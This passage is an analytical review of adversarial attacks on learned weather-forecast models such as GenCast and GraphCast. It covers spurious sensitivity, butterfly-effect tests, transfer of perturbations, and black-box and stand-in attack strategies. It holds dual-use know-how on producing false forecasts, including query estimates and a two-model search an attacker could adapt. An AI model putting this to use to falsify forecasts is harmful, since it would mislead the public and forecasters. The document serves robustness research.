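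Froelich and Engelke describe malicious attacks and the study of extreme events as two uses of one method. The two uses differ in what people do with the result. Whittaker and Di Luca present their heat wave as hypothetical. If someone substituted their initial condition for the real analysis, the heat wave would become the kind of false event that Arif and colleagues warn about.

The most useful difference from research on attacks is that weather scientists check whether their perturbations are realistic. A perturbation that works only because of a flaw in the model doesn't help them learn about the atmosphere, but an attacker can still use it, because an attack only has to change the model's output. Researchers who study attacks therefore have less reason to test their perturbations in another model or against observations.

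Restricting only the code for attacks would do little to prevent manipulation. Standard software computes the gradients, and the code for both the heat-wave storylines and the rainfall interventions is public. The rainfall method includes the approximation that made the GenCast attack computationally practical. A ready-made attack program would save work, but anyone who understood the scientific code could adapt it by changing the loss and the budget. Access to the initial condition of an operational forecast would remain the larger obstacle.

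Researchers could also apply tests from this scientific work to any adversarial perturbation. They could compare it with the estimated analysis error at each location, as ECMWF does for its ensemble, and compare its growth with that of random perturbations and singular vectors of the same size. They could also add it to the initial condition of a physics-based model. A negative result would need careful interpretation, since Ueyama and colleagues warn that an unbalanced perturbation may quickly die out in such a model.

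Observations from the first 12 hours could provide another test, but they probably could not reveal a problem in a single forecast. Isaksen and colleagues found differences so small that they magnified them 25 times to show them on a graph, and they needed two months of forecasts and a very large number of measurements to establish them.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* describes storm-control experiments in which one simulation stands in for the real atmosphere. The controller cannot see that simulation's full state and must plan from observations assimilated into a model. A study of attacks prepared in advance could use the same setup to test whether a perturbation computed from a forecast of the next analysis still works when added to the analysis itself.

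## Atmospheric instability or a fault in the model

Researchers who attack weather models usually conclude that the models are at fault. Arif and colleagues call weather prediction models "inherently non-robust", and Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of learned models unless all the data sources can be trusted. The reasoning behind such conclusions has three steps:

1. A tiny change to the initial condition made the model forecast a storm.
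2. A sound model would not respond to such a tiny change in this way.
3. The model is therefore faulty.

The second step holds for image classifiers but may fail for weather models. The atmosphere is chaotic and amplifies some small changes, so a sound model has to amplify them too.

A model shows spurious sensitivity if it responds to a change in its initial condition in a way that the real atmosphere would not. Nobody can rerun the atmosphere with one temperature altered, so in practice the best available physics-based model has to serve as the reference.

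A forecast from a falsified analysis is wrong whether the model's sensitivity reflects real atmospheric instability or a fault in the model, because the real atmosphere never underwent the change. If the instability is real, a physics-based model given the same analysis would also go wrong, and retraining the learned model would not help. Otherwise, the learned model has a fault for developers to repair.

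### How far an error of 0.05 °C grows

Forecast errors of ordinary size grow roughly exponentially. An initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*, where *T* is the doubling time. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* gives doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours for three learned models, similar to classical estimates for physics-based models. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that the variance of the wind among ensemble members doubles in about a day. Variance is proportional to the square of the error, so the error itself takes about two days to double.

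| Doubling time of the error | Growth in two days | 0.05 °C becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2 times | 0.10 °C |
| 33 to 37 hours | 2.5 to 2.7 times | 0.12 to 0.14 °C |
| 24 hours | 4 times | 0.20 °C |
| 5.4 hours | 490 times | 24.6 °C |

The last row shows the growth needed to match the attack on GenCast. At the largest budget, the attack's typical changes of 0.05 to 0.07 °C raised the forecast temperature in the target city by an average of 24.6 °C, or 350 to 490 times as much. Ordinary error growth cannot account for this, but the comparison is unfair to GenCast in several ways.

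The doubling times are for average errors, while the attacker searched for a pattern that grows unusually fast. Such patterns exist in physics-based models too. In the January 2002 case, a computed change of 1.2 °C over Japan altered ECMWF's two-day forecast by up to 12 °C, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 14 hours.

The calculation also compares an average over the globe with the change at a single point. A change of 0.05 °C at each of GenCast's 65,160 grid points has a total size, the square root of its summed squares, of 12.8 °C. If a forecast could concentrate all of it at one point, that point would warm by 12.8 °C without any growth in the total. The atmosphere can't concentrate a signal from the whole globe in two days. But GenCast takes in about 80 values at each grid point, so an attacker could reach a comparable total by changing the values over just a tenth of the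 globe.

Errors grow exponentially only over a middle range of sizes. Very small errors grow much faster, and growth stops once the two forecasts differ as much as two unrelated days of weather. In Selz and Craig's most detailed physics-based simulation, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so the errors grew about 300-fold. That is nearly as much as in the GenCast attack, in a quarter of the time. But those errors began at a thousandth of the usual analysis uncertainty. A wind error of 0.001 metres per second would have reached only 0.3 metres per second, and the growth then slowed. Selz and Craig estimate that the faster growth dominates below about 10% of current uncertainty. The GenCast perturbations, at 5 to 7% of the background error, are just below that threshold, so a physics-based model might amplify them somewhat faster than the table suggests.

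Finally, the figure of 0.05 °C depends on how Imgrund and colleagues scaled their budget. Their scaling could also mean that typical changes were around 1.5 °C. In that case, the forecast changed by only 16 times as much, and the doubling time would be about 12 hours, close to that of the Japanese case.

The forecasts are better evidence of a fault than the growth rate. If the increase in Ho Chi Minh City was near the average, GenCast forecast a temperature that no tiny change could produce in two days, because no air that hot could arrive from elsewhere. Its forecast of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea during a summer heat wave is almost as hard to explain. At least part of GenCast's response at the largest budget is therefore probably spurious. The smaller budgets produced rare but possible weather, so those forecasts do not show whether the cause is atmospheric instability or a fault in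 the model.

### Tests of the butterfly effect

In 1969, Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that small-scale errors can spread to larger scales so quickly that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. Smaller initial errors grow faster, so each further improvement in observations extends the forecast by less. Selz and Craig call this the butterfly effect and distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of a chaotic system to its initial conditions.

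Their first study, *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), tested Pangu-Weather. Tiny initial errors grew far too slowly in the model, wrongly implying that better observations could extend forecasts without limit. Initial errors as large as those in current analyses grew much as they do in physics-based models, though with some deficits.

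The 2026 study tested six learned models on forecasts starting on 26 June 2021, a date with strong thunderstorms over North America. It added five samples of ECMWF's estimated analysis uncertainty, scaled down to a thousandth of their size, to the initial condition. It then did the same with ICON, a German physics-based model, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 km. In ICON, the perturbations grew fast at first at every spacing, mainly in areas of rain.

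Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and the second version of FourCastNet showed some, but it was spread over the map with no relation to rain. Much of it came from rounding errors on graphics processors, which calculate with limited precision. These errors were larger than the tiny perturbations. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared, and GraphCast's ensemble spread shrank about fivefold. They could not run GenCast this way. After about two days, errors grew at similar rates in all the learned models and in ICON.

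Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause. Analyses are not accurate enough for a network to learn from them how differences a thousandth the size of the analysis error affect the weather. A well-trained network that produces a single forecast should instead learn the average outcome, which changes little when the input changes slightly.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same slow growth in networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. PlaSim's output involves no data assimilation, so errors in the analyses cannot be the cause. They instead attribute the slow growth to missing detail in the training data.

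One experiment used a small chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and 12 networks of identical design. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast accurately but showed no butterfly effect. Those that saw all the variables at every time step showed very fast error growth, and their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. With its 24-hour network, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour network repeatedly, tiny errors grew almost as fast as in ICON, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A perturbation's effect on Pangu-Weather may therefore depend heavily on which of its four networks the experimenter uses. The fast growth was not fully realistic, because it did not consistently occur where rain was falling, and at the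 finest scales the differences among forecasts exceeded the variation in ERA5 by more than is physically possible.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that a learned model is not necessarily wrong where it disagrees with a numerical one. Numerical models have known shortcomings, and much of what researchers believe about the butterfly effect comes from those models. Selz and Craig trust the numerical models more on this question, but for a different view they cite Vonich and Hakim, who obtained skilful GraphCast forecasts beyond 30 days.

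Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50-member ensembles from four learned models, including GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The spread grew realistically in all of them at wavelengths of 4,000 km and more. At about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the expected variance and never reached the expected level. The learned models' members started from the same state and differed only through random sampling, so the results are indirect evidence about how the models respond to changes in their input.

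These experiments are evidence against the idea that learned models generally overreact to small changes, since the models respond too weakly to tiny errors and about correctly to errors of ordinary size. But none of the experiments used optimised perturbations, so they do not rule out an excessive response to a few special patterns.

### Tests with random noise

Random noise hardly changed FourCastNet's average forecast, and Hurricane Florence stayed largely intact in the second version's forecast. Independent noise at every grid point is an easy test of robustness, though such results are sometimes taken as evidence of it. The noise consists mostly of fine, unbalanced detail. A network that smooths its input removes this detail, and a physics-based model largely disperses it as waves.

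The pattern of the noise affects the quality of ensemble forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bülte and colleagues, who built ensembles from Pangu-Weather with three kinds of perturbation: independent noise, perturbations from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and random fields that preserved approximate physical balance. The balanced random fields gave the best probability forecasts, but all three ensembles were overconfident, with too little spread for the size of their errors.

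A stricter control moves a computed perturbation elsewhere without changing its pattern. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) computed a perturbation that strengthened a storm in the second version of FourCastNet. When they shifted it 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north, the forecast hardly changed. The model was therefore responding to where the perturbation was relative to the storm, as the atmosphere would, and not only to its shape.

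### Learned gradients and physics-based adjoints

The storm was Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Baño-Medina and colleagues back-propagated from the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay to the initial condition 36 hours earlier. They compared the gradient with one computed using the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based regional model. Two of them, James Doyle and Carolyn Reynolds, had published the COAMPS gradient with other colleagues in 2014.

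The two gradients looked very similar. Both showed that the storm was most sensitive to moisture in a narrow filament stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, and had the same S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind. The learned model's gradient was coarser and had lower peaks.

The researchers then used the gradient to build a perturbation of at most about 1 metre per second and 1 °C. It raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing its sign had nearly the opposite effect. Where the energy was originally 200 m²/s², an increase of 70 m²/s² raises the wind speed from 20 to 23 metres per second. COAMPS had responded similarly to its own perturbations. So a computed perturbation can have a realistic effect in a learned model, at least when it is about as large as the analysis error.

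Some of the details were less convincing. The forecast also depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, though the researchers know of no physical reason why it should, and it relied heavily on geopotential. The surface pressure changed less than in COAMPS, which suggests that the learned model's variables are not linked in a fully consistent way. The researchers compared the results only by eye, and the two models used different grids, variables and initial conditions.

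Tian and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating Machine Learning Weather Models for Data Assimilation*, which compared gradients from GraphCast and NeuralGCM with those of MPAS-A, a physics-based model. According to a summary in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), GraphCast's forecasts were about ten times too sensitive to moisture. The forecasts also kept a false sensitivity at the location of the perturbation and lacked the expected sensitivity upstream, where the air comes from. NeuralGCM's gradients were noisy from one vertical level to the next.

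The false local sensitivity may come from GraphCast's design. The network computes the change over six hours and adds it to the present state, so the new temperature at a point includes the full old temperature there. When the wind has carried that air away, the network has to have learned a change that cancels the old temperature. If the cancellation is imperfect, some false sensitivity remains.

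The excess sensitivity to moisture is the most relevant to attacks. If GenCast has the same sensitivity, it could help explain why false forecasts of extreme rain required smaller perturbations than false forecasts of heat or wind. Nobody has published the same comparison for GenCast.

Both studies compared models that differ in many ways, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to what the networks learned. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* by using a simpler system, a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on simulations of the fluid and compared the networks' gradients with the adjoint of the same simulation.

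All four networks forecast well, with relative errors below about 12% after 100 steps. Their gradients differed much more. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the gradient has exactly the right pattern, and 0 means its pattern is unrelated to the right one. A network whose forecast did not depend on the initial condition would have an error of 1.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity to the adjoint | Relative error of the gradient |
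|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

AFNO is the design behind the original FourCastNet. The Swin Transformer was the second most accurate forecaster, but its gradients were no better than those of the least accurate network. Each network responded to actual changes in the initial state much as its own gradient predicted, so the gradient errors came from what the networks had learned and not from the linear approximation.

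If the learned and true gradients have the same length, a similarity of 0.3 means that a small perturbation along the learned gradient changes the real system only 30% as much as it changes the network's forecast. Most of the forecast's response to an attack would then be spurious. This figure comes from an idealised fluid, and weather models may do better or worse, but it shows that a network can forecast accurately and still have incorrect sensitivities.

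### Too stable and too sensitive at once

Learned models respond too weakly in the butterfly tests and sometimes too strongly to perturbations computed from their gradients. One model can do both because natural errors and computed perturbations have different patterns.

Suppose the analysis errors *x* and *y* at two neighbouring grid points each have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and their correlation is 0.99. Suppose also that the temperature somewhere else two days later really changes by *x* + *y*, but a learned model's forecast of it changes by 5(*x* − *y*).

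| Change to the initial condition | Real response | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, typical size 1 °C | 2.0 °C | 0.7 °C |
| Most effective changes of at most 0.1 °C | 0.2 °C | 1.0 °C |

The model responds to the difference between the temperature changes at the two points. Natural errors are almost equal at both points, so the model hardly responds to them. An attacker who raises one temperature by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 gets a response five times the largest that the atmosphere would give to changes of that size. The atmosphere would not respond to this pattern at all, because it responds to the sum of the two changes, which is zero.

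Training could easily leave such a fault uncorrected. Neighbouring temperatures in ERA5 rarely differ in this way, so a wrong response to their difference adds little to the training loss, much less than a wrong response to a common pattern would.

Independent noise would expose the fault in this example, but not necessarily in a model with millions of inputs, where the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. By the earlier estimate, noise as large as the background error might change GenCast's temperature forecast for a city by only about 0.1 °C, so a model can pass every noise test and still have the fault.

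### An experiment to decide a given case

To find out whether a particular attack exploits the atmosphere's instability or a fault in the model, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Run the learned model from the original and perturbed initial conditions. For GenCast, use the same random noise in both runs, as Selz and Craig did, so that the difference comes only from the perturbation.
2. Run a physics-based model from the same two states and compare the change in the target quantity, such as the temperature in the chosen city.
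3. Repeat both runs with half the perturbation and with its sign reversed, to see whether the response is still roughly linear.
4. Repeat them with the perturbation moved elsewhere, and with random perturbations of the same size, balance and spatial scales.
5. Use an adjoint or a nonlinear search to find the perturbation of the same size that most changes the target quantity in the physics-based model.

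The last step is needed because a weak response in the second could mean two different things.

| Response of the physics-based model to the attack | Its largest response to any perturbation of that size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as the learned model's | At least as strong | The atmosphere is probably unstable to this change |
| Weak | As strong as the learned model's | The learned model amplifies the wrong pattern |
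| Weak | Weak | The learned model is too sensitive overall |

Many cases will involve both atmospheric instability and a fault in the model. If an attack raised the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C in GenCast and by 3 °C in a physics-based model, about 88% of GenCast's response would be due to a fault in the model and the rest to atmospheric instability.

Pu and colleagues ran their typhoon perturbation in a physics-based model, where it moved the storm about as far as it had in the learned one. Nobody appears to have run the same test on the GenCast attack, although the attack's code and the physics-based model ICON are both public. Selz and Craig found that ICON reproduces the main features of the butterfly effect even at grid spacings of 40 and 80 km, so a useful first test would not need the finest grid.

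If the perturbation was unbalanced, a weak response in the physics-based model would be inconclusive, because the model might disperse the perturbation as waves within hours. Researchers could remove the unbalanced part and run both models again. If the learned model no longer responded, its original response depended on a state that the atmosphere does not sustain. Extreme rain would be the hardest case, because physics-based models differ on where thunderstorms form. Researchers would need several such models, or one run at several resolutions, to distinguish a fault in the learned model from one in the physics-based model.

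The networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on PlaSim have the perfect reference that is otherwise lacking, because PlaSim is the true atmosphere for them. Researchers could attack one of these networks by altering a single temperature, then rerun PlaSim with the same change to see exactly how much of the network's response was spurious. This would show whether a network can forecast a global atmosphere well and still have this kind of fault, though it would not settle whether GenCast has it.

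## Transfer to other models

A perturbation transfers if it also affects a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it. In the toy atmosphere, the gradient of the final *b* is (16, 13), so raising both variables by 0.01 raises the forecast by 0.29. Suppose a second model of the same atmosphere has the gradient (20, −4). The same perturbation raises its forecast by 0.16, so 55% of the effect transfers. The best perturbation for the second model, which raises *a* and lowers *b*, raises that model's forecast by 0.24 but the first model's by only 0.03. Transfer between two models can therefore be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

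An attacker needs a perturbation that transfers between models if the target model's weights are secret or if forecasters compare several models. How researchers can interpret a transfer result depends on which second model they test.

| Second model | If the effect persists | If the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Another learned model | The atmosphere is sensitive to the change, or both networks learned the same fault | The fault is specific to the first model, or converting the perturbation to another grid spoiled it |
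| A retrained or fine-tuned copy | The weakness survives a change of weights, so attackers can use a public version against a modified one | The perturbation depends on the exact weights, though a new one may still work |
| A physics-based model | The atmosphere is probably sensitive to the change | The learned model has a fault, or the perturbation was unbalanced and dispersed |

Learned weather models can easily share a fault because most are trained on ERA5. If a pattern is rare in ERA5, two models may respond to it wrongly in the same way.

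### GenCast perturbations in GraphCast

Only one published study appears to have tested an attack's perturbation on a second learned model. Ueyama and colleagues added the perturbations that had removed extreme rain from GenCast's forecasts to GraphCast's input. GraphCast takes two six-hour steps to cover one 12-hour GenCast step, so they examined the rain after each six-hour step.

Without a perturbation, GraphCast also forecast extreme rain in the target boxes. The attack's perturbations reduced the rain in the Indian and Brazilian cases, but not by enough in a Japanese case. Perturbations from the researchers' own steering method clearly reduced the rain in India and Brazil and partly reduced it in Japan, and some of it moved to surrounding areas. The Japanese rain came from a typhoon, and Ueyama and colleagues point out that learned models disagree about typhoon structure even without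 an attack.

Steering transferred better than the attack even though its perturbations were smaller, so size cannot explain the difference. This makes the comparison more convincing than the researchers' other tests of realism, in which smaller perturbations had an advantage. However, they show maps of only three of the 219 cases and give no percentages. There may also be a technical problem, because their description, taken literally, means that GraphCast received two states 12 hours apart instead of the six hours it is designed for.

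The test shows that an adversarial perturbation can sometimes carry over to another learned model, at least for 12 hours, but it does not show why. Google DeepMind developed both models and trained both on ERA5, so the rain may have disappeared because the models share a fault. Ueyama and colleagues reasonably treat failure to transfer as a sign that a perturbation is physically implausible, but successful transfer is much weaker evidence that it is plausible.

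### Corrections for the 2021 heat wave

There is far more evidence for perturbations that improve forecasts. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, searched for the initial condition from which GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. The forecast from this optimised initial condition had 85% less error after ten days than a forecast from the ERA5 state, and the improvement lasted about 22 days.

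They then started Pangu-Weather from the same optimised state and found a similar improvement at ten days. They repeated the test with the perturbation smoothed to keep only wavenumbers up to 60 or 30, which removes features with wavelengths below about 670 or 1,300 km. The forecasts still improved by similar amounts, so the benefit did not depend on fine detail that might help only GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the perturbation mainly corrected errors in the analysis and did little to compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

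Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty* (2025). They ran eight learned models, including AIFS, GenCast and NeuralGCM, from the optimised state. They also ran them from the initial state of one member of a 250-member ECMWF physics-based ensemble. That member had forecast the heat wave accurately 12 days ahead. The eight forecasts from each state varied widely in accuracy. An initial condition that works well in a physics-based model may therefore also fail to transfer to learned models.

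In 1,000-member NeuralGCM ensembles, the researchers found that more than one initial condition led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that these initial conditions may not be closer to the true atmosphere, and that their errors may cancel the model's errors. But their conference abstract gives no figures, and most models could have improved even with a wide spread among them. The eight models also include GraphCast, which should do better than the others when started from a state optimised for it.

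### Corrections on 732 dates

Vonich and Hakim's second study shows that a single case can be misleading. They optimised GraphCast's initial conditions for two forecasts a day throughout 2020, fitting each forecast to the following 14 days. This reduced the squared error at ten days by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% on every date. They then ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 optimised states.

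The improvement in Pangu-Weather was greatest at four days, when the error fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. These averages correspond to reductions of about 11% and 38% in root-mean-square error. Only about a third of the improvement transferred, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. The researchers now describe the perturbations as partly correcting the analysis and partly compensating for GraphCast's faults.

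Some of the loss may come from the conversion between models. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart, and the search could adjust both, but Pangu-Weather takes only one. Pangu-Weather also has no input for vertical wind or rainfall, so the corrections to those variables were lost. Vonich and Hakim also had to interpolate the states from a 1° grid to a 0.25° grid. An attacker moving a perturbation between these models would face the same obstacles, but the 21% figure may understate how well a perturbation would transfer between models with matching inputs.

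The perturbations were about as large as typical analysis errors. Their standard deviation across dates averaged 0.33 °C for temperature at 850 hPa and 5 metres for the height of the 500 hPa surface. In 12 more cases, the researchers used a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, for both the initial state and the target, and GraphCast's errors fell by at least as much. The improvement therefore does not depend on measuring its errors against the reanalysis it was trained on.

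Vonich and Hakim also ask whether their procedure is a kind of adversarial attack. They argue that attacks increase the error while their procedure reduces it, but this distinction is weak because a targeted attack also reduces the distance to a chosen forecast. A better argument is that each optimised forecast must match 56 successive states of the atmosphere. A perturbation that exploited one quirk of the network could produce a false value at one place and time, but it would be very unlikely to reproduce two weeks of real weather everywhere. They also found that ten times as many search steps brought little further improvement.

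Even so, transfer of a correction does not prove that a harmful perturbation would transfer. Both models learned to forecast what the atmosphere does next, so removing a real error from the analysis should help both. Neither learned to forecast a false heat wave from nearly the same state, so a perturbation that produces one in the first model has no similar reason to work in the second. An untargeted attack might transfer more easily than a correction, though, because a forecast can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. The 21% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for attacks.

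These long forecasts also differ from the six-week forecasts reported in October 2026 in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026). Vonich and Hakim's method needs data on the weather that followed, so nobody can use it to issue a forecast in advance.

### Searching with two models at once

In their latest study, Vonich and Hakim searched for changes to the initial condition that improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. At each of 400 steps per date, the program used GraphCast's gradients to propose a change, then ran a ten-day Pangu-Weather forecast from the altered state. It accepted the change only if both models' forecasts improved. When Pangu-Weather's forecast did not improve, the program could only adjust GraphCast's weights. It scored Pangu-Weather by the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface, summed over the ten days.

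This check narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%. The result shows that a search can favour perturbations that work in both models, even when the second model supplies forecasts but no gradients. It is not evidence of transfer to a third model, because the program had selected changes that reduced Pangu-Weather's error.

An attacker could use the same procedure but accept only changes that bring both forecasts closer to a false one. In the original study, weight adjustments accounted for the part of the improvement specific to GraphCast. An attacker could not adjust the target model's weights, so they would probably have to accept a weaker effect in GraphCast to get one that transferred. Nobody appears to have tried this with a false weather forecast.

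### Fine-tuned copies

Transfer to a fine-tuned copy matters in practice because NOAA's AIGFS is a further-trained version of GraphCast. If perturbations still work after further training, an attacker could compute them on the public GraphCast model and use them against AIGFS. No published attack study appears to have tested this. Froelich and Engelke attacked both GraphCast and a fine-tuned version, but do not report testing one model's perturbations on the other.

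The indirect evidence is mixed. A fine-tuned copy of a model keeps the original's design and most of what it learned, so it probably has many of the same weaknesses. But fine-tuning can change how a model responds to its initial conditions, as ECMWF's 2026 upgrade showed.

Vonich and Hakim also found that a small adjustment to GraphCast's weights could improve a forecast about as much as an optimised initial condition. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix and adjusts far fewer numbers than full retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning has a different aim, however, and might leave the model's response to an attack largely unchanged. Researchers could test this by running existing perturbations through the original and fine-tuned models.

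### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a similar model can only submit initial conditions and observe the forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 such queries would take 500 days if the system ran every 12 hours. They consider 1,000 queries very few for such an attack. With a forecast every six hours, the same number would take 250 days.

Besides the wait, the attacker would face different weather with each query, and so could not easily tell how much of the change in the forecast came from the perturbation. A model that samples its forecasts at random would add uncertainty. Every query would also require tampering with a real forecast, which someone might notice.

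The 500-day estimate does not apply if a service lets users run its model on their own initial conditions. The attacker could then repeat the same date as often as needed, and the number of input values would become the main obstacle. Suppose the attacker tests *k* random, independent directions out of *N* and combines the results into one perturbation. To first order, its effect is about

√(*k*/*N*)

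of the effect of a white-box perturbation with the same root-mean-square size. For 1,000 queries and GenCast's 10 million input values, this is 1%. At the largest budget in the GenCast attack, the average false warming would fall from 24.6 °C to about 0.25 °C.

Restricting the search to broad patterns would improve these odds. A map limited to wavenumbers up to 30 can be described by 961 numbers, so about 150,000 would describe both of GenCast's input states. A thousand queries could then achieve about 8% of the largest effect that broad patterns can produce. Broad patterns were nearly as effective as the full perturbation for correcting the heat-wave forecast, but nobody has shown that the same is true of attacks.

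Winkler and Denhard's method for Pangu-Weather chooses perturbation directions more efficiently and needs neither gradients nor an adjoint. From *k* perturbed forecasts, it can estimate how any combination of the perturbations would grow and select the fastest-growing one. This suits an untargeted attack, but the fastest-growing perturbation may not produce the specific forecast an attacker wants.

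Imgrund and colleagues suggest another way around the limit of one query per cycle, a universal perturbation. The same perturbation would have to work on many dates, so the attacker could refine it from one cycle to the next. The only related evidence is discouraging for an attacker. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of their 732 perturbations to every initial condition, GraphCast's error fell by only 1 to 2% over 30 days. Their perturbations also changed quickly with the weather, and those for temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two. But a search designed to find a universal perturbation might do better than an average.

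### Stand-in models

An attacker could train a stand-in for a secret model on its published forecasts, compute a white-box perturbation on the stand-in, and rely on the perturbation transferring to the secret model. Imgrund and colleagues consider this more feasible than querying the secret model directly, but expect it to be slow because the attacker cannot choose the inputs.

It might be faster than they suggest. Each step of a rollout is an example of how the model behaves, and a ten-day forecast has 40 six-hour steps. Four such forecasts a day would supply 58,400 examples in a year, about as many as there are six-hour steps in 40 years of ERA5. The examples would overlap heavily and cover only one year's weather, and they would be complete only if the service published every variable the model uses. But the attacker could fine-tune a public model, which should require less data than training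 from scratch.

A stand-in that forecasts accurately may still be of little use to an attacker, because its gradients can be wrong. The networks trained on a heated fluid made good forecasts of it, but their gradients were often inaccurate. If a stand-in's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target's, a small perturbation computed on the stand-in would be only 30% as effective against the target as one of the same size computed on the target itself. That could be enough to produce a false extreme if the white-box attack were much stronger than it needed to be, but not to make a storm follow a precise track.

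Deng and colleagues provide the closest practical example. Their stand-in for the cyclone tracker needed far fewer queries than estimating gradients by trial and error. But a tracker applies a few fixed rules to one moment at a time, so it is much easier to imitate than a global weather model.

An attacker would not need a substitute model to target many current systems. Mahendran and colleagues regard model theft as largely irrelevant to ECMWF because the centre regularly publishes its models. They consider it a greater concern for companies that build private systems on ECMWF's data.

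### Physics-based models as targets

Mahendran and colleagues dismiss attacks on physics-based models as too slow and computationally demanding, yet in the same white paper they call adjoints a "mainstay" of physics-based forecasting. Forecast centres have adjoint code, and ECMWF routinely uses it to build its ensemble.

The claim is therefore wrong for someone with a forecast centre's software and computers, though it fairly describes most outsiders' position. An adjoint is reliable only at short lead times, so a false storm two days ahead would be a more realistic aim than one ten days ahead.

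The distinction between learned and physics-based models is also becoming less clear. Whittaker and Di Luca used back-propagation to intensify a heat wave in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of the two. NeuralGCM's software computes gradients automatically, so nobody has to write a separate adjoint. The same would be true of a physics-based model rewritten in that kind of software.

Computing a perturbation on one model and applying it to another can take less effort than attacking the second model directly. Pu and colleagues computed a perturbation on the learned model FuXi that moved a typhoon about as far in the physics-based model WRF as it did in FuXi. This is the strongest evidence that a harmful perturbation can transfer from a learned model to a physics-based one.

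It does not extend to the GenCast attack. Pu and colleagues allowed wind changes probably more than ten times as large as the typical ones in that attack, removed fine detail during the search and did not choose where the storm should go. No published study appears to have run a perturbation from any of the attack papers in a physics-based model, and Vonich and Hakim have not tested their corrections in one either. Such a test takes more than adding the perturbation to the input, both because of the problem of balance and because, as Ueyama and colleagues point out, the two kinds of model prepare their data differently.

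## What image-classifier research does and does not teach

Many findings from research on image classifiers apply to forecasting with little change, but the field's definition of robustness does not.

### Robustness for labels and for forecasts

A classifier is robust at an input *X*, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of *X*. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) gives both this definition and one for models that output numbers. Such a model is robust if no change to the input smaller than ε moves its output by more than a fixed limit.

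A fixed limit on how much a forecast may change favours the wrong weather models. A program that always forecast the long-term average for the date would be perfectly robust but nearly useless. In the toy atmosphere, raising both variables by 0.2 really does raise *b* after two steps from 14 to 20.59, so a model that stayed within 1 of its original forecast of 14 would be wrong by at least 5.59. In *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting*, a white paper for ECMWF, Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026) therefore want robustness only as long as the model can still capture unstable weather.

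*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack, which differ in what they compare the perturbed output with.

| Definition | Perturbed output compared with | Example in weather research |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | The model's original output | Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast |
| Corrupted instance | The correct output for the original input | Zhang and colleagues' test of FourCastNet |
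| Error region | The correct output for the perturbed input | None of the published attacks |

For photographs, the three definitions usually agree because the correct label stays the same. They can disagree completely in an atmosphere that amplifies small changes. Suppose a learned model of the toy atmosphere forecasts 14.5 before the perturbation and 21 after it. The forecast has moved by 6.5 and is now 7 away from the original truth, so the attack succeeds under the first two definitions. But the forecast's error was 0.5 before the perturbation and is now 0.41 relative to the new truth.

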